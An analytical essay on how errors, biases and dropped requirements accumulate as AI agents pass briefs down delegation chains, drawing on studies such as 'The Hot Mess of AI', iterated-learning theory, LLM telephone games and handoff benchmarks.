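The researchers asked whether advanced AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently (as a "hot mess"). They gave a fixed model the same question many times. The squared bias is the squared distance between the average response and the correct answer, and the variance is the scatter of the responses around their average. *Error-incoherence* is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It ranges from 0, when the model repeats the same mistakes every time, to 1, when its average response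 to each question is correct and all the error is variance.

They collected at least 30 samples per question. For most multiple-choice questions, they used ten different sets of worked examples and sampled three answers with each set. A check with 100 samples from one model showed that the overall averages stabilized after about 30 samples, although the values for individual questions might not.

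Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The models answered science questions from the GPQA benchmark, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and safety questions on subjects such as being disconnected. They also worked on programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The researchers grouped the questions by how long the models reasoned about them, and the programming tasks by how many actions the models took. Error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning or more actions.

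Longer questions also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues made a second comparison within each question. They split the attempts at the median length and found much higher error-incoherence in the longer half, although accuracy was similar in both halves. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, so asking a model to think longer evidently has a different effect from natural variation in how long it thinks.

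To compare these results with a delegation chain, we need to translate the terms. Hägele and colleagues square the bias of each question before adding, so their bias includes b and task-level bias, and opposite leans on different questions do not cancel. Their variance includes both noise and run-level bias. If we scored a chain in the same way, variance's share of the error would be

(dω² + σ²)/(d(b² + τ² + ω²) + σ²).

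This share falls with depth whenever b or τ is nonzero. The simple model therefore predicts the opposite of what Hägele and colleagues found, and at least one of its assumptions must be false in their experiments.

### Why variance's share might rise

Well-specified tasks may involve almost no bias per step. A model might misunderstand the question at the start, or lack a fact, and then add only noise as it works. If this initial error is c, variance's share of the error after d steps is dσ²/(c² + dσ²). With c and σ both equal to 3, the share rises from 50% after one step to 90% after nine, as in the experiments.

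The tasks fit this description fairly well. Multiple-choice questions and unit tests have definite targets, and Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had no meaningful mismatch between the stated and intended objectives. They expect bias to dominate where such a mismatch exists. A model can also look back at a multiple-choice question at any point in its reasoning, whereas a subagent usually sees only the latest brief. A bias that enters at one step of reasoning therefore has less opportunity to carry over to the next than it would in a chain of delegation.

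In *The Specification Gap* (2026), the scores of single agents running Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku fell from about 88% to about 55% as the specifications for 50 programming tasks lost detail. The two models stayed within two percentage points of each other at every level of detail. Over three runs, the standard deviation of Haiku's score was at most 0.7 points. It would have been about 7 points if each task had been an independent pass-or-fail event with a 55% chance of success, so most of the loss was probably systematic. But the scores measure only how often the agents failed, not whether they misread the missing details in a consistent direction.

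Run-level bias may also count as variance. Suppose b is −$1,000, ω is $2,000, σ is $3,000 and there is no task-level bias. After 25 layers, 93% of the squared error comes from bias that persists through the run. The method of Hägele and colleagues would still classify 81% of the squared error as variance, because most of the persistent error comes from bias that varies between runs. Errors can therefore grow linearly within each chain even when error-incoherence is high.

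One of the paper's researchers drew a similar distinction in a comment on RobertM's *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical LessWrong post. The researcher explained that the team measured how consistent errors were across samples and did not study whether errors within a single transcript are correlated. But run-level bias of constant size can't explain the rise in variance's share of the error. In the example above, that share falls from 93% at the first layer to 81% at the 25th. For it to rise, the run-level bias would have to be larger in longer runs. This could happen if long runs gave a model more chances to commit to an unusual approach, but the published results don't show whether it does.

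The difficulty of the questions and the way the benchmarks score them may also matter. If a model's code passes a unit test with probability p, the average squared error is 1 − p, of which (1 − p)² is bias and p(1 − p) is variance, so variance's share is p. If the model always passes 95 of 100 easy tests and always fails the other 5, variance's share is zero. If it has an even chance of passing each of 100 harder tests, the share is 50%. Harder questions can thus raise error-incoherence without any accumulation of error, but they could also lower it if the model fails them every time.

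Pass-or-fail scoring can also exaggerate noise. Suppose we scored the spending chain only on whether the final ceiling stays above $80,000. With the two-value layers, about 91% of chains pass at depth 9 and about 35% at depth 25. Variance makes up the same percentages of the score's error, while noise makes up only 50% and 26% of the squared error in dollars. Noise's share still falls with depth under both measures in this example, so bounded scores alone don't reverse the prediction.

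Comparing attempts within each question rules out the simplest version of the difficulty explanation, but it does not prove that longer reasoning causes inconsistency. On some questions, a short argument may plausibly support only one answer while longer arguments can support several, so longer attempts would vary more because of the question. A model may also reason for longer because it is already undecided.

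One experiment in *The Hot Mess of AI* is more like a delegation chain than the others. Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. At each step, the model received only its current position and predicted the next move, much as a subagent receives only its brief. Error-incoherence rose with the number of steps, although it levelled off in the smaller models. But these models always produced their most probable output, so the same starting point led to the same path. The variance was between starting points, which is closer to task-level bias than to noise, so the experiment is weak evidence that noise dominates in a chain.

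Of these explanations, low bias per step fits the rise best, and differences in difficulty probably affect the comparison between questions. The findings are therefore a good reason to doubt that every long process accumulates bias. They don't show what happens when agents repeatedly restate a loosely specified task, because none of the experiments included that.

### Criticism and newer evidence

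RobertM argues that "incoherence" is a misleading name for the share of error due to noise. A model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth would be highly incoherent by this definition, even though both errors are tiny. Similarly, in a delegation chain, that share does not show whether the brief is within the client's tolerance.

RobertM also objects to the claims about model size, arguing that incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most of the experiments. He accepts that the researchers could honestly have reported that incoherence increased with task length. A commenter on his post finds even that increase unsurprising, because both people and models make more mistakes on complex tasks.

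Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on *The Hot Mess of AI*, replied that the relationship with size is complex but the effect of length is "extremely robust". He agreed that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy and revised it. The paper's conference abstract uses "incoherence", while a revised version of the paper uses "error-incoherence" to make clear that the measure concerns only the composition of the errors.

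According to the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues did the research in summer 2025, so the models are now more than a year old. Nobody appears to have published a replication on newer models. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests seven models on a related question, whether each model's probability judgements are consistent with each other. A model's probability for an event should equal the weighted average of its probabilities under each possible circumstance. Across models, longer reasoning did not predict better or worse consistency, and the two most consistent models reasoned the least, using about 400 and 500 tokens per answer. This consistency is different from error-incoherence, because a model can give perfectly consistent probabilities that are all wrong. The result therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the effect of length that Hägele and colleagues found.

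## When restatement pulls toward a fixed point

The additive model assumes that each layer passes on all of the deviation it receives, but real agents may not. An agent that reads an unusually low spending ceiling may raise it toward what it considers normal for such a project, which removes part of the earlier error. Deviation then stops growing at some depth, and bias may never overtake noise. If the client wanted the low ceiling, though, the same pull can erase that request.

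### The retention model

Let s, the *retention factor*, be the share of the existing deviation that survives the next layer. If D(k) is the deviation after k layers, then

D(k+1) = sD(k) + b + e,

where b and e are the layer's bias and its random part, as before. Setting s to 1 gives the additive model. If s is 0.8 and a brief puts the client's ceiling $10,000 too low, the next layer keeps $8,000 of that error and then adds its own.

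When s is below 1, the deviation has a limit. Its average stops changing once D = sD + b, which gives

limit of bias = b/(1−s).

Multiplying a deviation by s multiplies its variance by s², and each layer then adds a variance of σ². The variance stops changing once these two effects balance, which gives

limit of noise = σ/√(1−s²).

In the spending example, where b is −$1,000 and σ is $3,000, the limits are as follows.

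| Retention factor | Limit of bias (downward) | Limit of noise | Typical error | Share of squared error from bias | Layers until bias reaches 90% of its limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2,000 | $3,464 | $4,000 | 25% | 4 |
| 0.8 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $7,071 | 50% | 11 |
| 0.9 | $10,000 | $6,882 | $12,140 | 68% | 22 |

In the long run, then, bias exceeds noise only if retention is high. Comparing the squares of the two limits gives the condition

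s > (σ² − b²)/(σ² + b²),

which is 0.8 in the example. Equivalently, the crossover depth d* of the additive model must be smaller than (1+s)/(1−s). That threshold is 3 for s = 0.5, 9 for s = 0.8 and 19 for s = 0.9. With a crossover depth of 100, bias will never dominate unless s is above 0.98.

In short chains, a retention factor slightly below 1 makes little difference. With s = 0.9, the accumulated bias and noise after three layers are each about 10% smaller than in the additive model, and bias first exceeds noise at about layer 10 instead of layer 9. But by layer 25, the typical error is about $11,500 instead of $29,155.

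Levelling off may also keep a brief within the client's tolerance. In the additive model, half of all chains reach the $80,000 limit by about layer 16. With s = 0.8 and the two-value layer, none do, because even if every layer made the larger cut, the shortfall would approach $4,000/0.2 = $20,000 without reaching it. With s = 0.9, about 7% of the briefs deep in a chain would be below $80,000, so a long enough chain would almost certainly cross the limit at some point.

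### Where the fixed point lies

The *fixed point* is the value toward which repeated restatement pulls an instruction. In the example with s = 0.8, the fixed point is $95,000, and each layer moves the ceiling, on average, a fifth of the way toward it. One layer therefore lowers a $100,000 ceiling by an average of $1,000 and raises a $90,000 ceiling by the same amount.

Suppose a second client sets a ceiling of $200,000. If the agents can check each brief against the client's original request, the fixed point may move with the request, to $195,000, and the error stays at $5,000. If they see only the latest brief and expect projects of this kind to cost about $95,000, the fixed point stays at $95,000. The first layer then cuts the second client's ceiling by $21,000, and the shortfall eventually approaches $105,000. The gap between the two clients' ceilings shrinks from $100,000 to about $10,700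 after ten layers and $1,150 after twenty, so an agent that deep in the chain would receive almost the same ceiling whichever client it was working for.

This second kind of pull produces task-level bias, which is largest for clients with unusual wishes. An engineer who tested the chain only on ordinary budgets would find almost no bias.

In a strict chain, where each agent sees only the last brief, restatement can pull a figure toward what the agent expects but not toward the original request, which the agent has never seen. Other details in the brief might make the agent's expectations fit the task better. If the brief mentions a conference for 2,000 people, for example, the agent may expect a larger budget. The fixed point would still reflect the agent's expectations and not the client's figure.

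### Retention above 1

When the retention factor is above 1, later layers enlarge the errors they receive. An agent that reads a reduced ceiling might conclude that the client is short of money and reduce the ceiling further. With s = 1.1 in the spending example, the accumulated bias after 25 layers is about $98,000, which brings the average ceiling close to zero, and the accumulated noise is about $71,000.

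Even then, bias does not take over completely. A random error in the first layer grows by the same 10% per layer as the accumulated bias, so both eventually grow exponentially and the ratio between them levels off. In this example, bias's share of the squared error approaches 70%. If the noise were ten times the bias, that share would approach only 17%, and the random errors of the first few layers would largely determine whether a chain ended too high or too low.

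Bias's share approaches 100% only when s is exactly 1, so the rule that bias always dominates a long enough chain holds only in that case. It is still a good approximation when s is close to 1 and the chain is much shorter than 1/|1−s| layers, which is 10 layers for s = 0.9 and 100 for s = 0.99.

*Agent Drift* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents' stability declines at an accelerating rate, as it would with s above 1. The agents' stability score fell by 0.08 points per 50 interactions over the first 100 interactions, and by 0.19 points per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions and don't show how real agents behave.

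### Estimating retention

An engineer who has recorded the figure at every layer can plot each layer's figure against the previous one and estimate s as the slope of the best-fitting line. The fixed point is where the line gives an output equal to the input.

The growth exponent is a poor guide when s may differ from 1. With s = 0.8 in the spending example, the exponent is about 0.9 at the first layer, 0.3 at the ninth and almost zero at the 25th. With s = 0.9, it is 0.9 at the fifth layer. In the additive model, an exponent that close to 1 would indicate almost pure noise, but here bias accounts for 35% of the squared error.

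The retention factor can't be inferred from the steady growth that Fan and colleagues found in chains of tool calls either. The distortion of each response would stay roughly constant if retention were low, or if each response had its own facts to get right and inherited little from the last. The total distortion also depended heavily on the scoring method. Over 30 calls by a Mistral model, it was 27.1 when the score counted only factual mismatches and 5.1 when it compared only overall meaning. Growth rates from studies that score texts differently are therefore hard to compare.

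### Iterated learning and serial reproduction

Researchers on language and memory worked out the theory of such chains before language models existed. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) models a language that each generation learns from the one before. A learner hears some utterances, infers which language produced them, and produces utterances for the next learner. Each learner starts with a *prior*, the probability it gives to each possible language before hearing anything. After hearing the utterances, the learner uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities, and the result is called the *posterior*.

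Griffiths and Kalish proved that if each learner picks a language at random according to these posterior probabilities, then as the chain gets longer, the chance that the last learner speaks a particular language converges to that language's prior probability, regardless of which language the chain started with.

The proof begins with a learner whose language is drawn from the prior. That learner's utterances occur with the frequencies the next learner would expect before hearing any. Averaged over those utterances, the next learner's posterior equals the prior, so the next learner's language follows the prior too. A standard theorem then shows that chains from every starting point converge to the prior, provided that every language can eventually give way to every other and the chain does not simply alternate. Intuitively, this is because the original language enters the chain only once,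 while the prior influences every step.

The theory also covers features without a numerical scale. Suppose agents change "must" to "should" in 10% of restatements and "should" to "must" in 2%. In Griffiths and Kalish's two-language example, the long-run frequency depends only on two such rates, so one sixth of the briefs would eventually contain "must", whatever the client wrote. Each layer multiplies the influence of the original wording by a retention factor of 1 − 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.88. A clearer brief might lower both rates and slow the process, but the original wording would still eventually lose its influence.

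The result has exceptions. A chain can enter a state it never leaves, such as when an agent drops a requirement from a brief. And if learners always choose the most probable language instead of sampling, the outcome depends on how much information each learner passes on, as well as on the prior. A model at a temperature of zero is arguably closer to these learners.

*A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction* (Xu and Griffiths, 2010) applied the theory to quantities on a scale. In serial reproduction, each person reproduces something from memory, and the next person sees only that reproduction. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett used the method in 1932, when an Egyptian hieroglyph resembling an owl turned into a cat as successive participants redrew it.

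In Xu and Griffiths's model, people who briefly see an object reproduce a compromise between the size they saw and the size they expected, plus a random error. This is the retention model, with the expected size as the fixed point. The weight on the size they saw is

s = 1/(1 + v),

where v is the variance of the perceptual noise divided by the variance of the prior. Retention is therefore low when people see the object poorly or have firm expectations. By analogy, a vague brief and an agent with firm expectations should produce a strong pull.

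The compromise makes sense in a single reproduction because it makes people's estimates more accurate on average if their expectations are sound. An agent that moves odd-looking figures toward normal values might likewise make the average handoff more accurate. But over many layers, the same habit would erase an unusual request that the client really meant.

Xu and Griffiths tested the model with pictures of fish. They taught two groups of students to recognise farmed fish, which had an average width of 3.66 cm for one group and 4.72 cm for the other. Each student then saw a fish for half a second and adjusted another fish to match it from memory. Each group formed a line of 18 students, who passed 120 widths from one student to the next. The average width after the first student was about 4.2 cm in both groups. After the eighteenth, it was 3.20 cm in one group and 3.68 cm in the other.

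The change each student introduced had a slope of −0.34 against the width they saw, so retention was about 0.66. A chain with that retention loses more than 99% of an initial difference within 12 steps. In such a chain, bias would outweigh noise in the long run only if the crossover depth were below about 5.

The group with the larger trained average ended with wider fish, as the theory predicts, but both groups ended below the averages they had learned. Xu and Griffiths attribute the shortfall to a general expectation about fish that participants already had. In a second experiment, participants unknowingly reproduced their own earlier answers, and the chains behaved similarly. This behavior evidently came from repeated reconstruction, whether by one person or by several with similar expectations.

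### Telephone games with language models

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, looked for fixed points in chains of language models. They gave a model a human-written text with an instruction to rephrase it without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it for a new text, or to continue it. They then passed the output to a new instance of the same model with the same instruction, and continued for 50 steps. They ran 1,800 chains, one for each combination of six models (now several generations old), three instructions, 20 starting texts and five random seeds. They scored each text for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

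For each model, instruction and property, Perez and colleagues fitted a line that predicts a text's final score from its initial score. If the line has slope s and intercept I, the fixed point is at I/(1−s), and they define its strength as 1−s. A slope of zero means that every text ends with the same expected score, whatever its initial score. To check the method, they estimated fixed points from the first ten generations, and these matched the outputs after 50 generations reasonably well.

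Their slope covers all 50 generations, so it greatly understates how much survives a single layer. If retention is the same at every layer, a slope of 0.1 corresponds to a retention factor of about 0.955 per layer. A fixed point can therefore be strong by their measure even though each agent changes the text only slightly. At that retention, bias would still dominate noise in the long run if the crossover depth were below about 43.

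Every combination had a fixed point by this method. Toxicity fell quickly to nearly zero. Positivity changed little when the instruction was to rephrase, and more under the two looser instructions. For the two Llama 3 models, positivity scores clustered around two separate values, which a single straight line can't represent. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B tended to lengthen them. An average across these models could show little change in length even though each had a consistent bias.

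The strength of the pull also depended on the instruction. The pull was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it and weakest when they rephrased it. Rephrasing is the closest of the three to passing on a brief. However, an orchestrator that breaks a task into parts and decides what each subagent should do has more freedom than a paraphraser, so its retention might be lower.

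Perez and colleagues also found that comparing models after one handoff can be misleading. When the task was to take inspiration, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one generation, but after nine, Llama3-8B's were much less toxic than Mistral-7B's. This can happen if the model that shifts less at first has a worse fixed point.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) gives further evidence that the wording of the instruction matters. It reports a re-run of another team's telephone game, in which 15 agents were told to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". When the researchers removed that phrase, the message's similarity to the original fell significantly faster, and the decline was not statistically distinguishable from that of agents told to be inaccurate. Similarity measures how much a message has changed but not in which direction, so the experiment can't show whether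 the phrase weakened a pull toward a fixed point or only reduced noise.

Chains of translation allow larger distortions. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English texts into another language and back for 100 rounds, and scored how well the facts in the returned text agreed with the original. On news articles, Llama-3.1-8B's average loss per round was 0.004 through French and 0.018 through Thai. For Mistral-7B, the losses were 0.007 and 0.038. A score between 0 and 1 can't fall by an average of more than 0.01 per round over 100 rounds, so the Thai figures can't describe the whole chain. They are more useful for comparing languages than for predicting the loss at a given depth.

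When Mohamed and colleagues chose one of two models at random for each translation, the models' errors did not cancel. Distortion was slightly higher than with either model alone when the text was translated through French, and between the two models' levels when it was translated through Thai.

One article in the experiment began as a story about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs wrote off a £50,000 car. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, the article described a bus that had been fined $50,000. After 50 rounds, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation. The number was still 50,000 after 100 rounds, so an engineer who recorded only the number would have measured no deviation, even though it no longer referred to the car's value.

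Repeated restatement can also settle into a cycle. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in succession. Each paraphrase tended to resemble the one two rounds earlier. On a scale where 1 is an exact match, the similarity averaged 0.60 for Llama3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. The pattern persisted when Wang and colleagues varied the prompts or alternated between models, and it also appeared in translation, polishing and clarification.

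In one of their examples, a sentence about senators "steamrolling the opposition" became one about "dominating the minority". Later paraphrases alternated between "dominating" and "overpowering", but "the opposition" did not return. A negative s in the retention model produces similar alternation, although the swings stay the same size only if s is exactly −1. An engineer who compared only neighbouring layers would keep finding changes and might mistake them for continuing drift. Models with stronger cycles tended to preserve meaning better, so the cycles don't necessarily mean that the instruction is lost.

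### Conversations in which the goal stays in view

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) concludes that drift in conversations levels off instead of growing without limit. In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while later messages made conflicting requests for a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. At each of eight turns, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the next words with those of GPT-4.1, the reference model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. In a second condition, they repeated the original constraints at turns 3 and 6.

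They then fitted the equation

change in divergence = a + c × current divergence,

where a and c are constants. The change is zero on average at a divergence of −a/c, which they call the equilibrium. The retention factor is 1 + c. Their estimates imply the following values.

| Model | Condition | c | Implied retention | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No reminders | −0.957 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
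| GPT-4.1 | Reminders | −1.250 | −0.25 | 0.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | No reminders | −1.049 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | Reminders | −1.007 | −0.01 | 15.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | No reminders | −1.432 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Reminders | −2.444 | −1.44 | 17.6 |

Reminders lowered the estimated equilibrium for two of the models but raised it slightly for LLaMA-3.1-70B. In a separate test, where models played customers of a shop or an airline, reminders reduced average divergence by 6% to 12%.

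Dongre and colleagues interpret a negative c as a force that restores the model to its equilibrium. But a negative c also appears without any such force. If someone rolls a die repeatedly, a six is usually followed by a lower number and a one by a higher number, and a regression of the change on the current roll has a slope of −1. Four of the six estimates are close to that value. This suggests that the divergence at one turn does little to predict the divergence at the next, which would not be true of an error that persisted and gradually shrank.

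The estimates are also uncertain. Each fit probably uses only seven data points, the changes between eight turns, because the rank correlations that Dongre and colleagues report are all values that seven points can produce. For LLaMA-3.1-8B with reminders, the implied retention is −1.44, so each departure from the equilibrium of 17.6 would be larger than the last and on the opposite side, and the fitted process would never settle there. GPT-4.1's equilibrium of 1.8 is also hard to reconcile with the statement elsewhere that its divergence from itself stayed below 0.05.

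The lack of a steady rise over eight turns is still useful evidence, but it may not apply to delegation. In these conversations, the model could see the original constraints and return to them at every turn. An ordinary subagent has only the last brief, so any pull that limits its error must come from its own expectations, as in the telephone games.

Chains that preserve the original request fall between the two cases. Claude Code's forks inherit the whole conversation, and the template of Li, Liu and colleagues passes the original inputs down unchanged. The conversations are probably the better comparison for such chains. But divergence measures the size of a difference and not its direction, so even for these chains the results can't show whether successive errors on a spending ceiling, for example, would tend in the same direction.

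## Errors that cannot cancel: lost requirements and rare large mistakes

The square-root law applies only to errors that can cancel, and no opposite error offsets a dropped requirement. If the client wants a conference venue with step-free access and one agent leaves that out of its brief to the next, the next agent won't know to put it back. Omissions therefore add up to a steady loss, even if agents make them at random.

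### A steady loss from random omissions

Suppose that a brief starts with N requirements and that each layer drops each surviving one with probability p, independently of the others. A requirement reaches depth d only if all d layers keep it, so

retained share = (1−p)^d.

The number of requirements lost has a mean of N(1 − (1−p)^d) and a variance of N(1−p)^d × (1 − (1−p)^d). With 50 requirements and a 3% chance of omitting each one at each layer, about 74% of the list survives ten layers on average. The average loss is about 13 requirements, with a standard deviation of about 3.

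Chance determines which 13 requirements disappear. If the same chain ran twice, on average only three or four requirements would be missing from both final briefs, and about 19 would appear in one but not the other. The number lost would still be similar in both runs, and bias accounts for about 95% of its mean square, even though an engineer who compared the two briefs might well conclude that the chain was noisy.

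In the first layer, the average loss is 1.5 requirements and the variance is about 1.46, so σ²/b² is about 0.65 and bias outweighs noise from the start. In general this ratio is (1−p)/(Np), so longer lists make the loss more predictable. For a single requirement the ratio is about 32, and we can predict only that it has roughly an even chance of surviving 23 layers.

The loss of requirements also fits the retention model. If L of the N requirements are already gone, the next layer drops p(N−L) more on average, so the retention factor for L is 1−p and the fixed point is N, where no requirements remain. Random variation shrinks as L approaches N because there is little left to drop, whereas a spending ceiling keeps fluctuating around its fixed point.

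Real requirements are unlikely to all have the same chance of being dropped. Suppose that half of the 50 have a 6% chance of omission at each layer and the other half are never dropped. The average is still 3%, and after ten layers about 38 survive instead of 37. But after 50 layers, 26 survive instead of 11. The loss slows down because the requirements most likely to be dropped tend to disappear first, so projecting from the rate in the first few layers overestimates later losses.

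An agent might restore a lost requirement by guessing it, but only if most clients would want the same thing. Agents also add requirements that the client never had, but an invented requirement does not replace a lost one.

### Williamson's model of control loss

Economists used the retained-share formula long before AI agents existed. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used it to explain why firms do not grow without limit. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, restate his model and quote it at length.

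Williamson used α for the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If α is the same at every level, a firm with n levels of hierarchy retains α^(n−1) of the top executive's intentions. This is the formula for lost requirements, with α = 1−p and d = n−1. In van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn's example, 90% of the instructions reach the middle manager intact and 95% of those reach the worker, so 85.5% survive both steps. The calculation assumes that losses accumulate and that nothing systematically compensates for them. Williamson argued that some control is lost even if everyone in the firm shares the same objectives. Shared objectives are also the natural starting assumption for a chain of cooperative agents.

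Adding a level to the firm multiplies the number of workers by the span of control, the number of subordinates each manager supervises. Useful output grows by less, because each worker now follows the top executive's intentions less closely. With a span of five and an α of 0.9, one more level means five times as many workers but only 4.5 times the output, so the firm needs about 11% more labour for each unit it produces. Beyond some number of levels, adding another reduces profit, and that number is larger when α is higher. An engineer who lets subagents start their own subagents faces a similar tradeoff, because more agents can read and search but each works from less of what the client asked for.

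Two other economists, Marris and Mueller, disagreed in 1980. They treated a message as a quantity and in effect used the retention model, with β in place of s. They argued that good monitoring could bring β below 1, which would let firms grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because it would require a copy to be more faithful than the text it was copied from.

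Their objection is right for a list of requirements, and Williamson's formula suits that case, because an agent cannot copy an item that is no longer there. The objection is weaker for a figure, because an agent can sometimes correct an implausible figure by moving it toward a normal value. The retention model therefore suits quantities.

### How much agents lose at a handoff

A ten-layer chain can keep 90% of the requirements only if each layer drops no more than about 1% of those it receives.

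Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, measured losses in a simulated retail bank where agents handled customer cases. Anti-money-laundering rules required the agents to escalate some cases and forbade them to escalate others. Li and Wang compared a single agent with a pipeline of three agents (intake, research and decision) and with an orchestrator that delegated to subagents. In the hardest cases, a fact that one agent discovered had to pass through two handoffs to reach the agent that had to act on it. Li and Wang counted the fact as lost if the words identifying it did not survive every handoff.

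| Model | Single agent | Pipeline | Orchestrator with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

If both handoffs are equally lossy, these figures give a p of about 34% for Qwen2.5-32B in the pipeline and 61% under the orchestrator, and about 2% and 3% for gpt-4.1-mini. But the counts are small, and one loss in 18 is compatible with a true rate across both handoffs from well under 1% to about 27%.

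The orchestrator running on Qwen2.5-32B found relevant facts in 27 of 100 cases, against 16 for the single agent. But 22 of those 27 facts were lost in handoffs, so the deciding agent had fewer facts to work with than if the orchestrator had never delegated.

Li and Wang also paired two kinds of case to see how such losses affect the decision. In the first, the customer's company had a hidden owner whom the bank had to screen. An agent found this fact in 10 cases, but it was lost in 8 of them, and the owner went unscreened. In the second, the customer shared a name with a politically exposed person (someone whose public office calls for extra checks), but a different date of birth and nationality showed that they were different people. The agents lost that fact in 14 of 16 cases, and the bank then escalated an innocent customer.

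Omissions always shorten a brief, but they can make the resulting decision either too lax or too strict. Like task-level biases, these errors could cancel in an average over many customers, but not for any single customer.

The experiment has limits besides its small counts. Only 8 of 596 runs met every condition for success, so the experiment shows how often facts disappear but provides little evidence of how often a good decision becomes a bad one. It might also have counted a fact as lost when an agent passed it on in different words. Both models are well behind current ones, and Li and Wang acknowledge that they have not shown the same effect in frontier models or ruled out that better handoff instructions would reduce it.

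In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) asked models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 to build AI agents for business tasks such as checking invoices. In one set-up, an orchestrator could question a simulated customer, but a coding subagent saw only the orchestrator's written instructions. In about 10% of builds, the exact names of the input and output fields went missing. Paraphrasing a field name is no better than omitting it, because a program usually can't find a field under the wrong name.

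The 10% is a share of builds, not of field names. A build has several names to lose, so the chance of losing any particular one is probably lower. Srivastava and colleagues found that the problem was worse in weaker models and absent in the strongest. Without the instructions to test and optimise its work, Opus 5 scored slightly higher in this divided set-up (55.7%) than in Claude Code (51.7%).

*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) describes the same failure in simulated company workflows. In the cases it examines, the parent agent often chose the right recipient for a subtask but left out information that the recipient needed. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways to lose a requirement without any attacker: the orchestrator summarises it away, an intermediate agent cuts it to save space, or the agent that combines the subagents' work never checks the result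 against it. In the third case, the requirement may still be in the brief, which would make the mistake one of execution.

Once an error is in a message, later agents seldom repair it. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers planted a wrong value in chains of a weak model. Of the chains that contained the value at the third handoff, 83% to 100% still contained it at the sixth, depending on the message format, so on average at least 94% of these errors survived each handoff. The experiment tested substituted values rather than omissions, but a missing item gives later agents even less to notice. When a strong model was instructed to re-encode the message faithfully, the same experiment found no gradual loss.

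In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) also found that delegating to an equally strong model did little harm. They placed a false record in a set of files and asked agents 180 questions about the files' contents. The table gives the number of wrong answers from each system for one type of false record.

| System | Orchestrator alone | Subagent of the same model | Weaker subagent |
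|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1 of 180 | 0 of 180 | 20 of 180 |
| Codex | 0 of 180 | 1 of 180 | 44 of 180 |
| Wang and Mannby's own test system | 0 of 540 | 11 of 540 | 553 of 900 |

Wang and Mannby conclude that the cause is a weak subagent and not delegation itself, and results from the two commercial products support this. In their own system, the increase from no errors to 11 is small but unlikely to be chance. Their test also gives an orchestrator little opportunity to lose anything, because the task is a single short question that passes through only one handoff. The test is good evidence that a strong subagent reads files about as carefully as its parent would, but it doesn't show that 50 requirements would still be intact after ten restatements.

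Overall, the evidence suggests that p depends more on the model than on how the agents are arranged, and that for the strongest models it may be too small to matter over one or two handoffs. But losses accumulate in longer chains, so if p is 0.5%, a list of 50 requirements loses about one item over four layers and about 11 over 50 layers.

### Repeated edits to one document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) contains the longest relevant test. It introduces DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that covers 52 professional fields, from accounting to music notation. A model receives a document and an instruction to transform it, such as splitting a ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it receives the result and the reverse instruction, in this case to merge the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return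 the original document. Ten round trips make 20 interactions.

This differs slightly from a delegation chain because the user gives fresh instructions in each session and only the document is passed on. But each session starts from the last session's output, without access to the original, so an entry lost from the ledger is as hard to recover as a requirement lost from a brief.

Laban and colleagues wrote a program for each field that breaks a document into its parts and scores how much of the original content is intact. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g in a recipe lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kg does not. The last column of the table shows what would remain after 20 interactions if every round trip retained the same share as the first.

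| Model | After 2 interactions | After 20 | After 20 at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 41% |

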